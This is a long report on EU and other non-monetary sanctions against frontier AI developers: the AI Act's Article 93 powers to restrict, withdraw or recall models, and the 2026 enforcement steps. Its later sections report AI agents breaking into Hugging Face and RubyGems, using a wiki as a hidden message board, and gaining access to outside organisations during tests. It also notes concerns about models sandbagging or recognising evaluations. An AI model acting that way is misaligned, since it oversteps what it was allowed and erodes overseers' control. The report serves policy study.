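# Non-monetary sanctions for noncompliant frontier AI developers

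## What sanctions other than fines are, and what they are for

A non-monetary sanction is a legally binding restriction or order imposed on a company for a breach, rather than a financial penalty. Safety regulators have used such measures for decades against factories, airlines and carmakers. Governments now hold, or want, similar powers over frontier AI developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train or release AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

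The European Union's AI Act provides for fines and other measures against providers of general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable kind that frontier developers make. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may also ask a provider to comply with its duties, take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the powers to fine providers, evaluate models and restrict access to them took effect on August 2, 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) called a recall the most severe measure in the Act.

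### Five measures and a court order

The mildest measure is usually compelled remediation, an order to correct a fault. The developer may have to add safeguards, retrain or delete a model, or let in an outside assessor. In 2021 the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) discusses the case in a history of how courts and agencies halt dangerous activities.

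A restriction limits where, to whom or with which functions a company may offer a model. Restrictions can also apply to companies that only use AI. A 2024 court order bars the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. A suspension halts an activity until the company meets stated conditions. California suspended the permits of the driverless-taxi operator Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

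Suppose a developer licenses a model to hospitals, which run it on their own machines. A withdrawal order stops the developer from supplying more hospitals. A recall order also ends the use of copies that hospitals already have. The AI Act's definitions, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, make much the same distinction for AI systems. The two orders have nearly the same effect on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and which customers reach over the internet. Customers hold no copy, so the developer can cut off both existing and new users.

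American car regulators use the word "recall" more loosely, to cover remediation as well. Their 2023 recall of two million Teslas consisted of a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, as Perez notes, and every car stayed on the road.

The ranking by severity is rough. An order to delete a company's best model counts as remediation, yet it would probably hurt the company more than a week's suspension. An order can also have a broader effect than its wording suggests. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was written as a restriction, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

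A court can impose any of the five measures through an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. On March 26, 2026, an Amsterdam court ruled against X, the social media platform, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, which users had been prompting to undress people in photographs. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court banned making and spreading such images of Dutch residents without their explicit consent. The court also prohibited X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to produce illegal content. The judgment therefore combined a restriction on functions with a suspension that would end once xAI fixed the fault. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) described the ruling as one of the first times a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for such tools.

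The Amsterdam order carries a penalty of €100,000 for each day of disobedience, up to €10 million. American and English courts enforce injunctions through contempt of court, the power to punish someone who defies an order. Contempt works well when the order is precise, but less well when the company controls how to carry it out. Perez gives the example of Apple, which had to let app developers link to outside payment options. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed a warning screen to users who followed the links. A federal judge held the company in contempt, and an appeals court upheld the finding but narrowed the remedy. The US Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the conduct in question. An order to make a model "safe" would raise the same problem more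 severely.

AI products most often disappear because their makers withdraw them. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, found that AI companies themselves led most content removals and product recalls, 97 cases in all. Such a removal or recall is not a sanction unless the law obliges the company to act, even if a government has pressed it heavily.

### Punishing, preventing and correcting

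A government may sanction a company to punish a breach, prevent further harm, or correct the fault that caused the breach. Macrory (2006), in *Regulatory Justice*, a review of business sanctions for the British government, wrote that a sanction should aim to change the offender's behaviour, remove any profit from the breach, suit the particular offender, be proportionate, repair the harm where appropriate, and deter others.

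A fine punishes a company directly, but it prevents and corrects violations only if the company responds in the right way. Suppose a regulator fines a developer for releasing a model without adequate safeguards. The developer can pay the fine and keep running the model with the same safeguards. Whether it improves them depends on how much managers expect the next fine to cost compared with the fix.

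The Macrory review gave reasons to doubt that managers will always respond well to fines. A large company can absorb a small fine as an overhead. It can pass the cost on to shareholders, employees and customers, none of whom made the decision behind the breach. Managers may also come to treat fines as a recurring business loss, without changing the procedures that led to the breach. The review, which covered British regulators in general two decades ago, objected only to relying on fines alone. It recommended new administrative fines, some with no upper limit, and powers for regulators to fine companies that ignored their orders.

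The Everalbum case shows that an order can take a model away from a company, which a fine cannot do. The company had collected the photographs to build a face-recognition model, and the FTC ordered it to delete that model. A fine would have left the company with the model, and so would an order to destroy only the photographs. The weakness, as Perez observes, is that outsiders cannot easily confirm a deletion, and the order relied on the company's sworn statement.

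Non-monetary sanctions can also punish, and the law may then allow them only if the business was at fault. *Administrative Sanctions in EU Law* (De Moor-van Vugt, 2012) describes a regulation on the EU budget that separates "measures", which put things right, from "penalties", which punish. An authority can make a business repay a wrongly paid subsidy whether or not the business was at fault. Excluding the business from future subsidies, or temporarily withdrawing its approval to take part in a scheme, is a penalty and requires intent or negligence.

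The line between protective and punitive sanctions is not very stable. When a man named Bonda lost access to farm aid for three years after a fraud, an adviser to the EU's highest court argued that the exclusion was not a criminal punishment, partly because its purpose was to protect public money. A long suspension of an AI developer could lead to a similar dispute over whether the regulator was protecting the public or punishing the company.

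A sanction can also involve money without being a fine. Law & More's *Penalty payment order (last onder dwangsom)*, a law firm's guide to Dutch administrative law, explains that a company can avoid a penalty payment by obeying the order in time, whereas a fine is due for something already done. The daily penalty in the Grok case comes from a civil court, but the defendants likewise owe none of it if they comply.

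### Orders that need no breach

An authority may also use any of the measures above as a preventive order, which stops or limits an activity because the authority judges it dangerous, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses improvement notices and prohibition notices for different situations. According to HSE's *Notices*, an improvement notice requires a breach of the law that is likely to continue or recur. It takes effect no sooner than 21 days after issue, and an appeal suspends it. A prohibition notice requires a risk of serious personal injury, but no breach. It can take effect immediately and stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal decides otherwise. The statutory test, in the section headed *Prohibition notices*, is that an inspector "is of the opinion" that such a risk exists. HSE's *Types of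 notice* recommends delaying the stop where an immediate halt would create new dangers, for instance by interrupting an industrial process mid-cycle.

Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on the same logic. After a second crash, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, Europe followed on March 12 and the United States on March 13. They acted on preliminary evidence, before any finding of cause. Perez stresses that the US grounding allowed aircraft to return to service once their operators had completed specified corrections, whether or not the accident investigation was over.

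The June 2026 order against Anthropic was preventive in this sense. The government used export-control powers and cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, and Perez reports no finding that Anthropic had broken a rule. Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission both kinds of power. It can ask a provider to comply with duties it has neglected. It can also ask for mitigation, under a clause that does not mention a breach, when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

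A company can avoid a sanction by complying with the rules, but it can comply with all of them and still receive a preventive stop order. The prospect of such an order gives a developer a reason to make its models less dangerous, or at least to make them look less dangerous to officials. Neither is quite the same as following the law, so the threat of a preventive order may not make companies comply.

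### Who gives the order, and how a company can contest it

Courts, regulators and ministers can issue these orders, and they differ mainly in how fast they can act. A court can act only after someone brings a case. A US court also requires more than a possibility of irreparable harm before it grants a preliminary injunction. A regulator such as the HSE or the US Federal Aviation Administration can act first and defend its decision in court afterwards. A government department under a minister can do the same if a statute gives it the power.

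The bodies that know most about frontier models often have no power to impose sanctions. Many governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and advise on risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked at the institutes of Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France, and found that none had enforcement powers. If such an institute discovers a dangerous capability, it must persuade the developer or another authority to act.

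Companies facing such sanctions have fairly standard protections. The EU's general rules on product safety, in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), require an authority to state the exact grounds for an order, notify the company without delay, and tell it how and by when it can challenge the decision. The authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to make its case before issuing the order. In an emergency the authority can skip that step, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterward and promptly review the order. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex (2024), extends these rights to providers of general-purpose AI models.

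As de Moor-van Vugt explains, EU courts have held that a company has the right to know and answer the case against it whenever a decision could harm its interests. This right applies even if the decision is not called a punishment. Criminal-style protections, such as the right not to incriminate oneself, apply to penalties but not to corrective measures.

An order must also be proportionate, or no harsher than the breach or the danger justifies, and judges can strike down a disproportionate one. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An order halting all frontier models after an accident at one company might well face the same objection.

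The drillers' court victory helped them less than it might have. Perez recounts that the department replaced the moratorium with another to the same effect. The trial judge treated this as contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the original measure. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Because judicial review may come too late to undo the damage from a mistaken stop, a careful regulator has some reason to hesitate before ordering one.

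We still need to find out whether the prospect of losing a model, or control over it, deters frontier developers better than the prospect of a fine, and whether regulators who have these powers use them. For AI in general, there is little record of regulators using them. Perez had two language models independently classify 1,213 publicly reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly eighty percent of them nobody and nothing stopped the system.

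## The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Few laws let a government stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. The EU's AI Act contains a power written specifically for general-purpose models. The European Commission exercises it through the AI Office, its department for supervising the companies that provide these models. The power's strength depends on a few articles whose wording leaves much unclear.

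### The duties behind the power

Articles 53 to 55 of the Act set out providers' duties. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative within it.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add other models based on factors such as their capabilities or number of users.

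Providers of models that reached the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Newer models have no such grace period. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models a company never releases.

### From an alert to an evaluation

An investigation can begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it also needs votes from a simple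 majority of members, or at least 31 of the 60. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

The Commission can also start without an alert, for instance after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. Such companies may be reluctant to complain. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) warned that a provider could retaliate against them by raising prices or degrading access.

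The usual first step is a request for information. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* explains that the Commission may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports.

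The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model on two grounds. The office may assess whether a provider is complying, but only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk category, particularly after an alert from the panel. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

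The testers' access to the model affects what the Commission can later prove. The Act mentions access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for such cases, also allows testers to get the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity.

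CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the draft version of this list "clearly disproportionate" and wanted API access to be the preferred method. Uuk supported the list, citing an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR had only limited access and warned that its setup could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance by a model. Uuk's argument is stronger for systemic risk, because a provider could dismiss a worrying result from API tests as an artefact of the setup, and a model might produce a reassuring result only because it recognised the test. The final regulation kept the broad list but requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

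### Three measures with different triggers

The European Commission's power over the model comes from Article 93, which allows it to request three types of measure "where necessary and appropriate", according to the Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a provider of a highly capable model leaves its weights poorly protected against theft, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55, but cannot use point (a) to tell the provider to improve its security. The omission may be a drafting mistake, or the legislators may have wanted the Commission to examine a model before dictating how its provider should manage systemic risk.

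Point (b), which requires no breach, partly fills the gap. The Commission may ask a provider to implement mitigation measures if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The concern must come from the evaluation itself, so a newspaper report, a leaked document or even an alert from the Commission's scientific panel is not enough. In the example of the poorly protected weights, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model before it could ask for better security under this point.

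Point (c) allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The point itself sets no conditions for such a request. Read literally, it would let the Commission seek the withdrawal of a model it had not evaluated, even one outside the systemic-risk category, as long as the measure was necessary and appropriate.

Most descriptions of the power are narrower than point (c), which does not require a case to be extreme. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats withdrawal as the most extreme response to noncompliance or serious systemic risk. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that the Commission could use these measures "in extreme cases and where necessary", as Cornelißen reported.

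The literal reading is probably correct that the Commission may seek a withdrawal without a full evaluation, but this matters less in practice because EU courts require measures to be proportionate. A withdrawal hurts a provider and its customers more than an added safeguard does, so it would be strange if the Commission needed a full evaluation to ask for the safeguard but could justify a withdrawal with less. If the Commission expects a lawsuit, it would therefore be wise to evaluate the model first, except in an emergency.

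### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or a measure under Article 93. In this formal exchange, the provider can, for example, explain its safeguards and internal testing. A provider cannot require the AI Office to hold one.

These dialogues differ from the informal "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with providers since 2025. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office turns to the informal talks first and uses its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

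A structured dialogue before an Article 93 measure can end in a settlement. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider avoids an order it did not help write, and the Commission gets safeguards without having to defend an order in court. The settlement can cover only mitigation of systemic risk, so a provider that has merely failed to publish a training-data summary cannot use it to close its case.

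Christoph compares the mechanism to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. The comparison works for how a case ends, but less well for what happens if the company breaches its commitments. Under competition law, the Commission can fine a company for breaching a binding commitment, but the AI Act's list of finable conduct does not mention commitments. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if a provider does not respect its commitments, although this only returns the Commission to where it was before. The Commission could still argue that breaching a binding decision infringes the Act itself, but no court has tested that argument.

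### What happens if a provider refuses

The AI Act backs the European Commission's requests under Article 93 with fines, even though "request" sounds weaker than "order". Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. A provider that openly refuses is acting intentionally. Requests can be weaker elsewhere in EU law. In a competition case, for example, a company does not risk a fine for ignoring a "simple request" for information.

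The procedural regulation supports the same conclusion. It refers to the Commission adopting a "decision requesting access" to a model, and under the EU treaties a decision binds the company to which it is addressed. The regulation has no matching phrase for Article 93, but a company that ignores a request under that article risks a fine, so the request is in effect an order.

Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The same cap applies whether a provider breaches its duties, withholds documents, denies access for an evaluation or refuses an Article 93 measure. Refusing to withdraw a dangerous model therefore carries the same maximum fine as refusing to hand over a document, although the Commission must take the gravity and duration of the breach into account. Christoph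 gives a lower cap of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

The fine may be too small to make a developer comply. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and earns €1 billion a year in profit from one model in the EU. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the developer expected only one fine, it would lose less by paying it than by taking the model off the market for a year. The Commission might try to fine it again for continuing to refuse, but Article 101 does not specify how.

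A penalty for each day of refusal would solve this problem, because the cost would keep rising until the developer obeyed. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount. But as Uuk pointed out, neither the Act nor the draft procedural regulation provided grounds, a procedure or a maximum for such payments. Two other EU laws on technology companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, provide all three. Uuk asked the Commission to supply the missing provisions, but the final regulation still mentions periodic penalties only in its rules on time limits, so the Commission would struggle to find a legal basis for imposing one.

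The Commission also cannot switch a model off itself. Regnier's claim that the Commission "can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" is slightly imprecise, since under Article 93 of the AI Act it is the provider that withdraws the model. For AI systems, by contrast, Article 79 lets a national authority prohibit or withdraw a system if the company responsible does not act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that coercive measures on national territory still require coordination with national authorities. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission ask a national regulator to seek a court order that temporarily restricts access to a service, but the AI Act's section on general-purpose models has no equivalent.

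The power therefore depends on the provider's cooperation, and the only clear penalty for refusing is a fine. A fine may well be enough to make a large company comply if it has offices, customers and bank accounts in the EU, since it would also have to explain its defiance to investors and business customers. A fine would be less effective against a company with few ties to Europe.

### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

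Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component that generates its answers. A provider can recall a system by getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Point (c) of Article 93 applies both terms to models without redefining them.

The definition of withdrawal is easy to apply to models because the Act defines "making available on the market" for both systems and models. The term means supplying them for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A provider that withdraws a model stops supplying it.

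The definition of recall is harder to transfer to models, because it refers to systems in the hands of "deployers", the organisations that use them. A model often goes first to another company, which builds its own product on it. If the Commission recalls the model, it is not obvious whether the provider must only cut off that company or must also ensure that the company's customers stop using the product. This question does not arise when the provider hosts the model, because every product built on it stops working once the provider ends access. It matters when other companies hold copies, and most of all when the provider has published the weights.

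A withdrawal can also hurt businesses that did nothing wrong. CCIA Europe stressed that measures against one model could affect a broad range of applications built on it. The businesses behind those applications would have reason to support the provider in court, and the Commission would have to consider the harm to them when judging whether a withdrawal was proportionate.

### Emergency orders and the procedural rules

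Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural regulation gives the Commission a faster power that the Act does not mention. The Commission may, by decision, order interim measures against a provider, such as keeping a model off the market. It must do so before it opens proceedings for a fine. It must also show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026.

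CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete this power. An implementing regulation may only fill in the details of the law it implements, and CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act provides for interim measures against AI systems but not against models. The objection has some force, because the Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions emergency orders. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 of the Act already lets it ask for a model's withdrawal and that Article 5(3) of the regulation only speeds this up, but Article 5(3) does not refer to Article 93.

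CCIA Europe also complained that a provider would have no right to be heard before an interim order. This complaint is weaker, because the clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers of general-purpose models the standard protections of EU product-safety law, including a prompt hearing after an emergency order.

Uuk welcomed the power but thought it too narrow. Uuk wanted the regulation to confirm that it covers models already on the market, and called it arbitrary that the power ends once the Commission opens proceedings. The final text changed neither point. The lack of confirmation probably matters little, because "making available" covers continuing supply as well as a launch. But because the power still ends when proceedings open, the Commission has only Article 93 if a danger emerges during them.

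An interim order requires a prima facie breach, so it is less purely preventive than a measure under point (b). In practice the Commission could often allege such a breach, since Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks, and a plainly dangerous model suggests that its provider has not done so.

The penalty for defying an interim order is also unclear. Article 101 allows fines for refusing measures requested under Article 93, but an order under the procedural regulation may not count as such a measure. The Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

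Different procedural rules will apply when the Commission acts against an AI system rather than a model. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, widened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems. According to Christoph, it gives the office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the model, and of AI systems within very large online platforms. A developer's own chatbot would be in the first group. The rules for these cases come from Articles 75c and 75d, and they were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared on November 19. Until the Commission adopts them, its procedure for a case against a chatbot will be less settled than for one against the underlying model.

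### Challenging the Commission in court

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It has two months to sue under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The court can annul only acts with binding legal effects, so the Commission might argue that a provider cannot challenge a mere "request" under Article 93 until it leads to a fine. That argument would probably fail, because the request exposes the provider to a fine that it did not face before.

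The EU courts can annul an Article 93 measure that is unlawful or disproportionate, but they cannot replace it with a milder one, such as a restriction instead of a withdrawal. By contrast, Article 101 gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it may cancel, reduce or increase them.

Under the treaty, an order stays in force while a company challenges it in court, unless the court suspends it. To win a suspension, the company must present a plausible case, show that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and persuade the judge that its interests outweigh the public's. Because a court can award compensation later, financial loss alone rarely counts as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival.

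Large technology companies have struggled to pass this test. In 2004 the president of what is now the General Court refused to suspend a Commission order requiring Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. In 2023 Amazon won a suspension of its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of advertisements, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024. A frontier developer could argue that its case is different because customers who switch to a rival during a long withdrawal may never return. But if the Commission had good evidence of danger, the public interest against suspension would also be stronger than in either case.

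### From an alert to a withdrawal

Suppose a Californian developer with a turnover of €20 billion offers a hosted model in the EU. The model is in the systemic-risk category and is too new for a grace period. Researchers report that it can help amateurs attack power grids, and 31 members of the scientific panel vote for an alert. The alert gives the developer nothing to comply with or challenge yet, but the developer could add safeguards immediately and hope that the AI Office doesn't pursue the matter.

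The AI Office asks for the developer's risk assessment and test results. The developer can supply them, refuse and risk a fine, or ask the General Court to annul the request, though it would have to show the court that the request binds it. The developer hands over the documents, but they do not settle the matter. After consulting the AI Board, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access to the model, including its weights. The developer can again comply or sue. Since a lawsuit would not suspend the request, the developer gives the testers access.

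The testers confirm that the model can plan such attacks and that users can get around its safeguards. These findings give the Commission the serious and substantiated concern it needs, and the AI Office opens a structured dialogue with the developer. This is the developer's best chance to settle. The developer could offer to block the dangerous requests, let outsiders test the new safeguards, and limit access to the model until the safeguards pass. If the Commission accepts, it makes the commitments binding and closes the matter.

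In this case the developer offers only to study the problem. The Commission says it intends to request mitigation under point (b) and gives the developer 10 working days to respond. The developer can still propose something better during that time. Once the request arrives, the developer can comply, or it can sue within two months and ask for a suspension. Here the developer adds a filter, but the testers get past it within a week.

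The Commission then gives the developer another chance to respond and requests, under point (c), that it withdraw the model. If the danger had been immediate, the Commission could have skipped the intermediate steps by using point (c) directly or by ordering interim measures for a suspected breach of Article 55. In court, the Commission can cite the failed filter to show that it tried a milder measure first.

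The developer can comply by ending access for customers in the EU. If it complies and sues, it avoids a fine for noncompliance but loses sales until the judgment. If it wins, it can also claim damages, although EU law requires it to show that the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious. The developer can also keep selling the model while it asks the court for a suspension, but it risks a fine if the court refuses.

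If the developer keeps selling, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It can then impose a fine of up to €600 million, which the developer can contest in court. The model would remain available in the EU throughout, unless the developer stopped selling it or a national authority found another legal ground to block it.

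## How the European Commission used its powers from August to December 2026

Between August 2, 2026, when its powers took effect, and early December, the Commission used its power to request information and only talked about using the others.

The European Commission had announced beforehand that it would start gently. It called its informal technical compliance dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after August 2, perhaps more intensively. For providers already in these talks, the new powers therefore changed the consequences of refusing to cooperate more than they changed the routine.

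### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted by Cornelißen, told the news service Agence Europe that there were two strands, one on safety and security and the other focused more on copyright and transparency.

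Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave more detail about the safety questions in October. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the questions covered security, external evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

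Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. He had found the AI Office "very cooperative" before August. He inferred from the requests that the office now expected companies to have done the groundwork, such as drafting their documentation and appointing an EU representative. He thought it also expected them to have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act's duties, or to be complying in some other way.

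Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but a company that ignores one still risks a fine. Cornelißen points out that the Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer.

The requests can also lead to stronger measures, because an insufficient answer gives the AI Office a reason to demand access to the model.

The AI Office opened other ways to receive information at about the same time. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on a provider's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

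### Which companies received them

Early reports disagreed about whether the best-known developers received the first requests. Virkkunen revealed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but did not name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports her explanation that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Agence Europe likewise reported that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal talks. In September the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, which hinted that it had left them out. In October, however, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which suggests that both companies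 were included.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both received formal requests from the Commission. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October and reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission was assessing both companies' replies. According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

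The Commission probably left the two companies out in August because it was already talking to them, then sent formal requests when the talks produced too little. This would fit its stated policy. It would also mean that the companies at the centre of the summer's incidents received formal questions several weeks after about 30 others.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients, so it is unclear whether Google received a request in August or was one of the companies with which the Commission was still content to talk.

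### Reporting incidents "without undue delay"

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. A later report concerned a wiki in Graz, Austria, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this publicly on September 5. Two days later, the Commission confirmed to Reuters that the company had filed an incident report.

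Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen considers the date important because, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before September 5. If OpenAI reported a serious incident only in September, it would struggle to defend the delay.

It is less clear whether the wiki episode was a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. Messages on a wiki may not qualify, in which case OpenAI had no duty to report them. The Commission has not announced a finding on either question. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans, which sounds like a complaint about the content of OpenAI's report.

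### The recall statement of September 11

Virkkunen had written by September 1 that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Regnier was more specific at the Commission's press briefing on September 11, the day researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked the software package repository RubyGems in May.

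A journalist asked Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. According to the news agency AFP, whose report Cornelißen quotes, he replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models.

Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, and considers one unlikely but no longer unthinkable. The threat was vague and gave developers little indication of what they had to change to avoid a recall. In the remarks AFP reported, Regnier named no model, set no deadline and did not explain what would count as an extreme case. The Commission also declined to discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU.

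The Commission had also not announced an evaluation that could support such an order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10, but this work seems to have grown out of voluntary cooperation. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* had reported before August that Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model. Such tests can warn the Commission of a danger, but it needs an evaluation under Article 92 before it can request mitigation under Article 93.

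### Towards formal proceedings

On October 9, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office held a special meeting about developers losing control of their models, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face break-in and three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained access to outside organisations during tests. It also reported that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

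On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". It had therefore not yet demanded access to either company's models, requested a measure or imposed a fine. It also had not announced any such step against another provider.

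Under the procedural regulation that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, formal proceedings may end in a fine, but the Commission would have to make a separate request under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Whether the Act covers escapes during testing

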